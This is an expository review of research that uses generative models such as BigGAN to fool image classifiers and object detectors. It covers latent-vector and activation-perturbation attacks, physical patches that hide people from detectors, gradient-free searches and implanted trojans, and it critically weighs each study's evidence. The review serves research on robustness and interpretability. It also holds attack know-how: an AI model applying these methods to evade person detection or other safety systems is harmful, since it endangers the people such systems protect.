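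*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) mixed BigGAN's internal activations to make hybrids, such as a koala crossed with a teddy bear, and found that several pretrained classifiers disagreed on some of them. Such hybrids have no agreed true label, so it is unclear whether a classifier has misclassified them. Images made by mixing embeddings have the same problem.

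An attacker still has good reason to move the class embedding, since optimised embeddings could produce pictures that the original rarely or never gives. *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs* (2019) optimised BigGAN's class embeddings to make the samples of a class more varied, whereas the earlier latent searches it discusses changed only $z$. An attacker would have to limit the distance from the original embedding, with a tight limit in the few directions that change the image most, and have people check the labels.

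### How a bound on z trades appearance for strength

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) searched BigGAN's latent vectors for a patch, usually a picture of a dog, that makes an object detector miss the person it is superimposed on. The photograph shows a person whatever the patch looks like, so the true label is no longer in doubt, and the generator only has to keep the patch looking natural.

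For each candidate box $j$, a detector gives a probability $D^j_{obj}$ that the box contains an object and a probability $D^j_{cls}$ that the object is a person. Hu and colleagues minimise the highest product of the two, averaged over $N$ photographs $I'_i$ that contain the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\left[D^j_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^j_{cls}(I'_i)\right].$$

They add a small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches. After each step they clip every entry of $z$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$. This is a hard limit around zero, whereas Song and colleagues' distance term penalises moving too far from the starting vector but does not prevent it.

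The default, $\tau = 50$, is extremely loose. A Gaussian entry almost never exceeds 5, and at this setting BigGAN's 120 latent numbers could have a norm as large as $50\sqrt{120} \approx 548$, about fifty times that of a typical Gaussian draw. With so loose a limit, the patch looks natural mainly because of the range of images the generator can produce and where the search happens to stop.

Hu and colleagues tested the trade-off on five patches whose latent vectors differed in their largest entry, and asked ten people to rank them. As the largest entry grew, the patches tended to look less natural and to weaken the detector more. This small sample suggests the direction of the effect but isn't enough to estimate its size.

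A comparison with a patch optimised directly in pixels gives a better idea of how much looking natural weakens the attack. The comparison uses mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Hu and colleagues treated each detector's output on the unaltered photographs as correct, so the mAP is 100% without a patch. A lower mAP means a stronger attack. All the detectors date from 2020 or earlier.

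| Detector | Plain white patch | BigGAN patch | Pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 69.6% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.9% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3tiny | 66.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 72.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4tiny | 59.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.4% |

The BigGAN patches were far more effective than the white patch, which only covers part of the person, but the pixel patch was stronger still against every detector. Hu and colleagues optimised a separate BigGAN patch for each detector but used the same pixel patch against all of them, so naturalness may weaken the attack more than these results suggest.

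They also asked two groups of 24 people which pictures looked natural. In the examples they print, between 62.5% and 75% rated the BigGAN patches natural, compared with 8.3% and 50% for two earlier patches and 100% for a photograph of a dog.

The results also depended on the class and generator. YOLOv4tiny's mAP was 25.2% with a BigGAN peacock, about three times the figure for the dog, and 34% to 40% with anime faces from StyleGAN2, another GAN.

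When Hu and colleagues required one patch to work under all their simulated changes of position, angle, folding, blur and occlusion, the mAP rose to 60.4%, about the same as with a plain white patch. They suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a patch that works under all of them, but the same result could occur if the optimiser failed to find one that exists.

### The starting vector and the generator's repertoire

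The 8.7% for YOLOv4tiny came from a lucky starting vector. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) gives results from three starting vectors, with an average of 14.95% and a standard deviation of 4.44. The patch in the main paper is one of the three, so these figures imply that the other two results were both near 18%. Two runs can therefore differ by a factor of two with the same method, detector and data.

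A patch's appearance also depends on the starting latent vector. In *AdvART*, Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) ran Hu and colleagues' method from several latent vectors, and some of the patches looked unrealistic with both BigGAN and StyleGAN. They also point out that the method can only make objects that the GAN learned to draw. Their own method optimises pixels towards a chosen picture, and 20 people gave its patch an average naturalness score of 94%, compared with 48% for the GAN patch. This comparison is weak because they were promoting their own method and showed people only one patch of each kind. The unrealistic patches are better evidence, because they contradict the claim that BigGAN guarantees a picture of the chosen class.

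In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) set BigGAN's class to "daisy" and searched for a patch that would hide all the objects in a scene, including those beside the patch. The patch turned completely black. Randomly changing the brightness and contrast during the search prevented this and kept the flower visible.

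They then compared patches that had to work on many photographs, using 45 test images. The detector's mAP fell from 43.8% to between 3.8% and 4.4% with BigGAN patches, but a plain black square, used as a control, reduced it to 4.2%, so by this measure the search added almost nothing. The search did make the patches more effective against the detection of people, where average precision was 80.3% without a patch, 55.2% with the black square and 32.0% to 41.8% with BigGAN patches.

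A penalty on the distribution of the latent entries is one way to keep the search among ordinary images. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, used small GANs to make logos that detectors mistake for traffic signs. They compute the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the entries of $z$ and add a multiple of

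$$D_{KL} = -\log\sigma + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

to the loss. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between a Gaussian with that mean and variance and the standard one. It is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, so it discourages latent vectors that are too short as well as those that are too long. Without it the logos looked visibly artificial, though this was the researchers' own judgement and not a survey. Like a fixed norm, though, the penalty hardly rules out a vector with one large entry and zeros elsewhere. With 128 entries, the penalty on such a vector can be as low as 0.004.

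By 2023, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, were making such patches with a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients through the target can estimate them from its answers. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) does this in a GAN's latent space, again against object detectors. It adds $n$ small random vectors to $z$, generates a patch from each, and uses the resulting losses to estimate which way to move. A common form of the estimate is

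$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathcal{L}(z+\sigma u_i)-\mathcal{L}(z)\right]u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\sigma$ is a small step size.

If the loss is roughly linear over such steps, the expected squared error of $\hat g$ is $(d+1)/n$ times the squared length of the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of variables. Keeping the error no larger than the gradient therefore takes about 121 random trials per step when searching BigGAN's 120 latent numbers, compared with about 49,153 when searching the 49,152 values of a 128×128 RGB image. Pixel attacks can narrow this gap by searching only smooth or coarse changes, which involve fewer variables.

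Some services return only a label, without a score. For this case, *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) adapts HopSkipJump, an existing attack on pixels, to the latent space of StyleGAN2. An encoder network finds latent vectors for two photographs, one of a source person and one of a target person. The search starts at the target's vector and moves towards the source's, keeping only points that the classifier still labels as the target. Every result therefore fools the classifier, but results vary in how closely they resemble the source.

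On a classifier of 307 faces, latent search was much better at first. After 1,000 queries, its average LPIPS distance from the source was 0.119, compared with 0.287 for the pixel attack. After 20,000 queries, the pixel attack was ahead, with 0.029 to latent search's 0.049. Latent search changes large features early but can't make the fine pixel adjustments that lie outside the generator's range. Na and colleagues measured latent search's distance from the generator's reconstruction of the source, not from the original photograph, so its figures leave out whatever the encoder lost. They report that some results were unconvincing even when the two latent vectors were very close.

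## Attacks that change the generator's internal activations

A search over BigGAN-deep's inputs can adjust at most 256 numbers, but an attacker who also edits the generator's internal activations can adjust millions more. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used such edits in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* to compare how classifiers respond to coarse changes, such as to a building's shape, and to fine ones, such as to a brick's texture. They found that adversarial training on pixel changes made ImageNet classifiers easier to fool with coarse changes.

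They describe their method as the first to change a generator's activations rather than only its input. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already done something similar by adjusting the variables that control an image's style at each layer of StyleGAN, along with the random noise added at each layer.

### How the attack works

The attack treats the generator as a chain of blocks, $G = g_n \circ \dots \circ g_1$, and adds a perturbation $p_i$ to the output of each one:

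$$a_0 = z + p_0, \qquad a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the set of activations that block $i$ passes on, and $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of each activation. If one activation usually varies between −1 and 1 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.5 is a moderate change to the first but a very large change to the second. Multiplying each change by the corresponding value in $\sigma_i$ scales it to how much that activation usually varies.

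The formula leaves out BigGAN's skip connections, which still feed the original class to every block while the attacker changes the activations. This probably helps keep the picture in that class.

Dunn and colleagues pick a wrong class $t$ at random for each image and use gradient descent to minimise the margin loss

$$\ell = \max_j f_j(x) - f_t(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $j$. The loss is zero once $t$ has the highest confidence. With 1,000 classes, reaching one chosen class is much harder than causing any error, so success indicates a serious weakness.

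This loss, like the attack term in Song and colleagues' search, falls just as much if the image changes so that it actually shows the target class. To prevent this, the attack joins all the $p_i$ into one vector and limits its Euclidean norm. Five human judges also vote on whether each image shows the intended class, before and after the change.

### Layer depth and the size of the change

Dunn and colleagues used the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, which has 18 places where they could add a perturbation. We can calculate the number of activations in each third of the generator from the grid sizes and channel counts that Brock and colleagues list for this model.

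| Places | Size of the grid | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| First six | the inputs, then 4×4 to 16×16 | 0.59 million |
| Middle six | 16×16 to 64×64 | 8.65 million |
| Last six | 128×128 to 512×512 | 59.5 million |

One position in the 4 by 4 grid corresponds to 128 by 128 pixels in the final image, and later layers can spread its influence further. Only a normalisation step, a simple nonlinearity and a 3 by 3 convolution follow the last residual block, so changing one activation in that block's output affects at most nine pixels. In the generator's last set of activations, each number sets one colour value of one pixel.

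Changes to early activations also pass through many learned layers, which turn them into recognisable features. When Dunn and colleagues changed activations in all the layers to make a classifier label a volcano "goldfish", the sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground. The finer changes included a slightly flatter slope and different textures in the trees and rocks.

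The layers of other generators follow a similar order. In GANs that generate scenes, *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019) found that early layers set the layout, middle layers set the objects and their attributes, and the last layers set the colour scheme. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses the similar order of StyleGAN's layers to choose between coarse and fine changes when testing classifiers.

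### How the limit grows

The norm limit starts at 1. After each optimisation step, Dunn and colleagues multiply it by 1.03 and add 0.1, so after $k$ steps it is

$$m_k = \tfrac{13}{3}(1.03)^k - \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

When the attack could change every layer, the mean perturbation magnitude that fooled an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, was 4.2. For a ResNet50 with adversarial training, it was 36. The limit passes 4.2 after about 19 steps and 36 after about 75, so a perturbation more than eight times as large took only about four times as many steps. A typical search took around 100 steps and about a minute on a single graphics card.

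The optimiser, Adam, initially changes each activation by roughly the learning rate of 0.03. Across all 68.7 million activations, one such step has a norm of about 249, far above the limit. Dunn and colleagues shrink the whole perturbation to fit the limit after every step, so the limit's schedule largely determines the perturbation's size. The magnitudes they report probably mostly reflect how many steps each attack needed, and a better search might find smaller perturbations.

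### Fine and coarse robustness

Dunn and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B4 and three ResNet50s. The EfficientNet-B4 was the most accurate ImageNet classifier whose trained weights they could obtain. Two of the ResNet50s were adversarially trained on pixel changes, one with an $\ell_2$ limit and the other with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. The table gives the mean perturbation magnitude that made each classifier predict the target class, so a higher number means a more robust classifier.

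| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Magnitudes should be compared only within a column, because a magnitude of 30 in the first six layers involves a different number of activations, and has a different effect on the image, than the same magnitude in the last six.

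Adversarial training helped greatly against fine changes. In the last six layers, the attack needed magnitudes of 141 and 102 to fool the adversarially trained classifiers, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary ResNet50. One sentence in the paper describes the magnitudes for the adversarially trained classifiers as lower, but this contradicts its table and conclusion. In the first six layers, the ordinary classifier was more robust, requiring a magnitude of 89 compared with 33 and 29 for the adversarially trained ones.

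No classifier did well overall. When the attack could change all layers, it found a successful perturbation for over 80% of the starting images, even at fairly small magnitudes. EfficientNet-B4 had no adversarial training on pixel changes, yet it matched the adversarially trained ResNet50s in the "all layers" and "middle six" columns.

The "all layers" column also shows that the search doesn't find the smallest perturbation. Attacking all the layers should never require a larger perturbation than attacking only the middle six, because the search could leave the other twelve unchanged. But for the $\ell_2$-trained classifier, the average is 36 for all layers and 21 for the middle six. This is probably because Adam changes every activation by roughly the same amount at each step. The last six layers hold 87% of the activations, so most of the perturbation goes into fine changes, which this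 classifier resists best.

This weakness in the search affects the comparison between classifiers less, because Dunn and colleagues used the same search, starting vectors and target classes for all four. However, they skipped images that a classifier got wrong before the attack, so the set of images differed slightly between classifiers. Each average in the table covers 95 to 161 images.

### Why pixel training might hurt

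Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mostly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore many of these, so it must rely more on coarse features. Some coarse features are also unreliable, such as a background colour that usually appears with a certain object, and the attack can exploit them.

They did not test this explanation, and lower accuracy could account for part of the effect. The adversarially trained classifiers are about 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50. If they are also less confident about the images they get right, a smaller change in their scores is enough to make them predict the target class. Lower confidence can't fully explain the effect, because the same classifiers were much harder to fool with fine changes.

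The attack can at least reveal when a classifier relies on coarse features. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on biased sets of photographs to give them known faults. For example, they taught one to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They then changed the activations in BigGAN's first six layers until the classifier switched its answer, and checked by eye whether the relevant feature had changed.

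The sky changed in the expected direction in 67% of the tests that began with a palace and 73% of those that began with a castle. For a classifier that told alps from volcanoes by colour saturation, the figures were 94% and 88%. For one that told mugs from cups by the side the handle was on, they were only 15% and 16%, either because the classifier had learned something other than the intended fault or because BigGAN was bad at making the necessary change. The researchers judged the images themselves and acknowledge that this was somewhat subjective.

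EfficientNet-B4, which had no planted fault, also failed at least 200 tests for every pair of classes tested. The changes that fooled it had no such simple description, so they don't show that it relied on coarse features that a person could name.

*Evaluating Robustness* also includes an experiment on handwritten digits, where adversarial training helped against fine changes but made no difference against coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues think this is because small, simple digits have few coarse features to vary. The harm they found on ImageNet may therefore depend on the kind of image.

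In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found another drawback of training against small perturbations. When they made small changes that altered what people saw in an image, classifiers trained this way wrongly kept their original answer. Dunn and colleagues found the opposite error, in which the classifier's answer changes although the true class stays the same. Both results suggest that resisting small pixel changes is a poor substitute for using the features that people use.

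### Leaving the generator's range

Changing the activations can take an image outside BigGAN's range. The last perturbation acts just before a function called tanh, which squeezes each colour value into the interval from −1 to 1. If $x$ is the finished colour value, a small perturbation $p$ changes it by about

$$(1-x^2)\,\sigma p.$$

This is ordinary pixel noise, except that it is weaker where a colour value is already near its minimum or maximum. Without a norm limit, an attacker could use this perturbation alone to turn BigGAN's output into almost any image, including static. The images look natural only if the perturbation is small.

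The similarity to pixel noise also helps explain the last column of the table, because adversarial training had already exposed those classifiers to changes much like those the late layers produce. By contrast, in 1,000 tests that changed only the first six layers, which make coarse changes, Dunn and colleagues found that every image moved much further from its starting point than the usual pixel budgets allow, which they give as 3 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 16/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

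A small perturbation is harder to define in the early layers. When each activation is measured in its own standard deviations, a typical set of activations from the first six places lies about $\sqrt{590{,}000} \approx 768$ from the average. A perturbation of 33 is about 4% of that distance, and one of 89 is about 12%. But ordinary activations all come from the same 256 inputs, so they vary together. Most combinations of small changes never occur in an unaltered BigGAN, and scaling each activation separately doesn't penalize those combinations more than the ones that do occur.

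The later layers may handle such unfamiliar activations badly. To avoid one case of this in their generator of handwritten digits, Dunn and colleagues added the perturbations before each ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding them afterwards could have produced negative values, which the next layer had never received in training.

Researchers who reconstruct images from incomplete measurements deliberately leave the generator's range, using a method called intermediate layer optimisation. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) describes how the method first finds the best latent vector, then looks for a change to the intermediate activations that reduces the remaining error. Stopping early or penalising the size of the change keeps the image from drifting too far. *Optimizing Intermediate Representations of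 Generative Models for Phase Retrieval* (2022) explains that changing the activations lets the generator represent images that no latent vector can produce.

This extra freedom can make images less realistic. *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (2022) reports artefacts and unnatural colours in images made this way. To reduce them, it trains a second model on the activations at an intermediate layer and uses it to steer the search towards activations that the generator normally produces. A similar model could guide an attack, which probably needs it more than reconstruction does. A reconstruction must at least match measurements of a real picture, whereas any change that moves the classifier towards the target class improves the attack's loss.

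According to *Integrating Intermediate Layer Optimization and Projected Gradient Descent for Solving Inverse Problems* (2025), researchers usually decide by experiment where to divide a generator's layers, and the choice often depends on the generator's design. The equivalent part of another generator may therefore control features of a different size than the first six layers of the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep do. Casper and colleagues avoid comparing layers by perturbing a small, fixed part of one layer's activations.

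The human judges in *Evaluating Robustness* checked whether the images were recognisable, not whether they looked real. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, tested both for an attack on StyleGAN's style variables. For 98.7% of the altered images, the majority of workers gave the correct label. Workers took 70.8% of the altered images for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered ones. Because the attack usually needed only 2 to 10 steps, these results suggest that short searches do little damage to realism. The figures don't cover BigGAN or the larger perturbations that adversarially trained classifiers required.

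### Later tests of the coarse-feature result

Three experiments from 2021 provide evidence on whether pixel training makes classifiers more vulnerable to coarse changes. They used classifiers from that year or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

In 2021, Dunn and colleagues made images that fooled EfficientNet-B4 or the ordinary ResNet50, then tested the two adversarially trained ResNet50s on them. (They give the $\ell_2$ limit used to train one of these as 3, but the 2020 paper gives 0.3. The 2021 figure is probably right, since it is the usual limit on ImageNet.) The table shows how often the adversarially trained classifiers gave the correct label.

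| Images made to fool | Kind of change | $\ell_2$-trained ResNet50 | $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixels | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | First six layers of BigGAN | 27% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Pixels | 36% | 32% |
| ResNet50 | First six layers of BigGAN | 25% | 22% |

Adversarial training clearly gave less protection against the coarse changes. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because people judged that only around 80% of the coarsely changed images had kept their original class. The experiment also can't show that adversarial training did harm, because the researchers chose only images that fooled an ordinary classifier, so each ordinary classifier misclassified all of its own test images.

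Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN to attack classifiers that sort images into ten kinds of scene. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for an ordinary classifier and to 6.3% for one trained on pixel attacks made with projected gradient descent, so that training helped very little. The test couldn't have shown whether pixel training makes a classifier more vulnerable, because the ordinary classifier's accuracy was already zero. The result also doesn't separate the effects of coarse and fine changes.

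The clearest support comes from Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*. A normalising flow is a generator that also runs exactly in reverse, so they could find a real photograph's latent vector, change it and generate an altered photograph. On small CIFAR-10 images, adversarial latent changes reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 58.8%, a relative fall of 38.2%. The accuracy of a classifier adversarially trained with projected gradient descent fell to 36.2%, a relative fall of 57.3%. Random latent changes also reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy more, with a relative fall of 9.4% compared with 4.8% for the ordinary classifier.

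Like Dunn and colleagues, Yüksel and colleagues found that pixel training made a classifier more fragile under large, structured changes, though they used a different generator, dataset and attack. They did not sort those changes by feature size, so their experiment can't confirm that coarse features are the cause.

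## Generated patches placed in photographs

Hu and colleagues searched BigGAN's latent vectors for patches that hide people from object detectors. Casper and colleagues made patches by changing BigGAN's internal activations instead, and pasted them into photographs to make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label. They also wanted each patch to be clear enough that a person could see what the classifier gets wrong and reproduce the mistake with ordinary objects.

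### Three forms of the attack

In a patch attack, the attacker perturbs the activations that one of BigGAN's blocks passes to the next. The remaining layers turn the perturbed activations into a small square image, which the attacker pastes into a photograph. Casper and colleagues found that patch attacks generally worked best, and that slightly changing BigGAN's inputs as well made them stronger.

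In a region attack, the attacker starts with a BigGAN-generated picture, picks a square of positions in one layer's grid, and replaces every channel there with learned numbers. The later layers process these numbers together with their surroundings, so the new feature can blend into the scene. This attack works only on generated pictures, because a photograph has no generator activations to replace.

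A generalized patch attack cuts the new feature out of such a picture to place it in a photograph. The attacker measures how much each pixel changed in the region attack, smooths the differences with a Gaussian filter, and keeps the 10% of pixels with the largest smoothed values. These pixels form a patch, which can be any shape, and the attacker can overlay it anywhere on another image.

All three forms limited how much of the image or grid the attacker controlled. Square patches could cover at most 1/16 of the image, and the limit for the other two forms was 1/8. Dunn and colleagues instead let the attacker change all the activations but limited the total size of the change.

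### One feature for many photographs

The attacker looks for a single perturbation $\delta$ that works on average over many random situations:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log f(y_{\text{targ}} \mid x') + R(x')\big], \qquad x' = A(x,\delta,t,l).$$

Here $x$ is a source image, $t$ a transformation and $l$ the patch's position, all drawn at random. $A$ combines them with the perturbation to produce the final image $x'$. The term $-\log f(y_{\text{targ}} \mid x')$ falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. The regularisation loss $R$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It can also include terms that disguise the patch as something other than the target class, one of which uses BigGAN's discriminator.

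For square patches, the transformations are random changes of colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective. The region and generalized patch attacks use only blur and horizontal flips, and a region stays in one place throughout the search.

Since $\delta$ is the same in every draw, a pattern that relies on one background or one exact position lowers the loss in only a few of them. The logarithm also produces a large loss whenever the patch fails completely. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.9 on half the photographs and 0.001 on the rest, while another gives it 0.3 on all of them. The first has the higher average probability, 0.45, but its average loss is 3.5, compared with 1.2 for the second. Minimising the loss therefore favours the patch that works moderately well on every photograph.

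The attacker controls how general the patch is by choosing the photographs from which $x$ is drawn. Drawing from every class gives a universal attack, while drawing only from photographs of bees gives a patch that has to work only on bees. In either case, the objective optimizes the patch only for conditions that the random draws include.

### How well the patches worked

Casper and colleagues mostly attacked a ResNet50, with full access to its internals. They measured the mean confidence in the target class, which is the probability the network gives that class, averaged over photographs containing the patch.

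The baseline patches were ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size. Their mean confidence was 0.0024, compared with 0.0018 for patches cut from the centre of such photographs. Probability spread evenly over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001. A successful patch must therefore do more than show an ordinary picture of the target class, although it may still exaggerate some of that class's features.

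The strength of the universal patches varied widely, largely because the target classes were random. Patches optimised directly in pixels were the least effective version tested, whereas Hu and colleagues found that pixel patches were stronger against detectors. Part of this difference may be because Casper and colleagues counted only patches that the network did not classify as the target class when shown alone, which could exclude some of the strongest pixel patches.

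To test the patches physically, the researchers generated another 100, printed the 10 with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. With a patch, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318 over the 90 photographs. That mean was more than half the patches' mean confidence before printing.

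A standard deviation as large as the mean implies that the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. The result describes the best 10 patches out of 100, not typical ones. Since each patch appears in nine photographs, the 90 results are not independent.

Patches transferred less reliably to a network that the attacker could not examine. Casper and colleagues optimised patches against seven networks at once and tried them on a ResNet50 outside that set. Many attempts failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1, about forty times the baseline. Casper and colleagues print only the best 5 of 64 attempts for each kind of patch. Two of the seven networks were adversarially trained ResNet50s, so the patches had already worked against the same design. A network with an unfamiliar design might be harder to fool.

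Casper and colleagues warn users of their code that success varies and tell them to run several trials. Requiring an attack to have more properties at once, such as universality, disguise and resistance to transformations, makes it weaker and slower to produce.

### Training on the patches

Adversarial training helped against these attacks in a small test. Casper and colleagues chose five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and trained the network to distinguish the two classes in each pair, using sets of 1,024 images. Half the images in each set had an adversarial change, so the network could not use the presence of a patch to tell the classes apart.

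Accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The gain was 60 points for patch attacks, 32 for region attacks, and 33 for channel attacks, which replace some of the generator's channels across the whole grid. Gains ranged from 13 points, for channel attacks on alligators and crocodiles, to 69 points, for patch attacks on scuba divers and snorkels.

These gains are hard to interpret. A rise of 69 points means the network started with an accuracy of at most 31%, worse than guessing, even though half the images were unaltered. Either it did badly on the unaltered images too, or the figures cover only the altered ones. The network may also have learned to resist these particular patches rather than the attack in general. Attacking the retrained network again would test this, but Casper and colleagues don't report doing so. Telling two classes apart is also far easier than telling 1,000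 apart.

### Testing an explanation with real objects

A patch that makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly may seem to show coloured balls, but a pattern in the patch that nobody notices might be causing the error. A person who sees only the balls could wrongly conclude that the network associates "bee plus coloured balls" with flies.

Casper and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another. If the coloured balls cause the error, a real object with coloured circles should cause it too. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. Other patches led them to suspect that blue objects could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and pasting in blue objects had that effect on some photographs.

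The choice of source image matters. Casper and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which optimises a picture to activate the network's output for "fly" as strongly as possible, but found little sign of traffic lights in the resulting pictures. A feature may push the network towards "fly" only when much of the image already looks like a bee, and the simpler method does not factor in the rest of the image.

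These examples are suggestive but weak evidence that people understood the flaw. The researchers decided by eye what each patch resembled. They allowed themselves up to 10 natural images for most of the attacks, and show only the 6 photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. The 97% therefore comes from a selected example and is not a success rate. Bees and flies are also similar classes, so almost any distracting object might sometimes change the classification from one to the other. Pasting unrelated objects into the same photographs would show how often that happens.

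### Finding the objects automatically

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, replaced the hand selection with an automatic search called SNAFUE. It works in four steps:

1. Make 10 adversarial patches by perturbing BigGAN's activations and inputs.
2. Pass these patches and 265,457 natural images through the target classifier, and record the activations just before its output layer.
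3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of an adversarial patch, leaving out any image for which the target class is among the network's top 10 guesses.
4. Paste these 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keep the 10 that raise the target confidence most.

SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. In most cases it found features similar to those that people had chosen. The researchers left out one earlier example, in which a pasted object was supposed to make the classifier label a traffic light as a fly, because the object had not caused that error.

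They then ran 5,000 attacks on a smaller network, ResNet18, pairing each ImageNet class with the five classes it was most often confused with. Of the 50,000 natural patches that SNAFUE chose, 6.9% caused the intended error on at least half the photographs, compared with 10.4% of similarly screened patches cut from photographs of the target class. Some of SNAFUE's patches were still informative, such as cats that made the network label envelopes as cartons.

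Unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects, since failing to recognise pedestrians could be dangerous. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half the photographs, although the synthetic patches from BigGAN usually did. SNAFUE may have missed suitable objects, but the synthetic patches may also depend on something that no real object has. If so, describing what a patch looks like does not explain why it works.

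The search can miss available features. When the researchers put four patches known to trigger errors among the natural images, SNAFUE's final 10 included the right one in only two of the four cases.

### Finding implanted trojans

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary classifier's flaws, so it is hard to check whether a patch has led a person to the right explanation. Casper and colleagues therefore implanted trojans, which are flaws deliberately trained into a network so that a certain trigger makes it give a chosen wrong label.

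They retrained a ResNet50 with 12 trojans of three types:

- Four patch trojans. For example, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Four style trojans, which respond to the look of the whole image. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans became a "ruler" 96% of the time.
- Four natural-feature trojans, which respond to an object that is already in the scene. A fork made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

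Implanting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers then used nine methods to make pictures of the likely trigger for each trojan. They produced 100 pictures per method and kept the 10 with the best loss. For each method, 100 people looked at these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

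Three of the methods used BigGAN: perturbing its activations as in the 2022 paper, retraining the generator to produce many different patches, and SNAFUE. The table shows how often people chose the right trigger, averaged over the trojans of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, perturbed activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| BigGAN, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
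| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualisation of the target class's output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patch optimised in pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualisation of internal neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The visualisation methods in the table optimise a picture to activate parts of the network strongly, using a small network to draw it. Two other versions built the picture from wave patterns and scored 12%, about the same as guessing. TABOR is an earlier method for reconstructing small triggers.

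BigGAN's advantage came from the natural-feature trojans, where its three methods scored between 71% and 80% and the best other method scored 45%. On patch trojans, visualising the target class's output did better than any BigGAN method. This is expected from a prior that favours natural images, since forks and sandwiches resemble BigGAN's training photographs more than emojis and green stars do.

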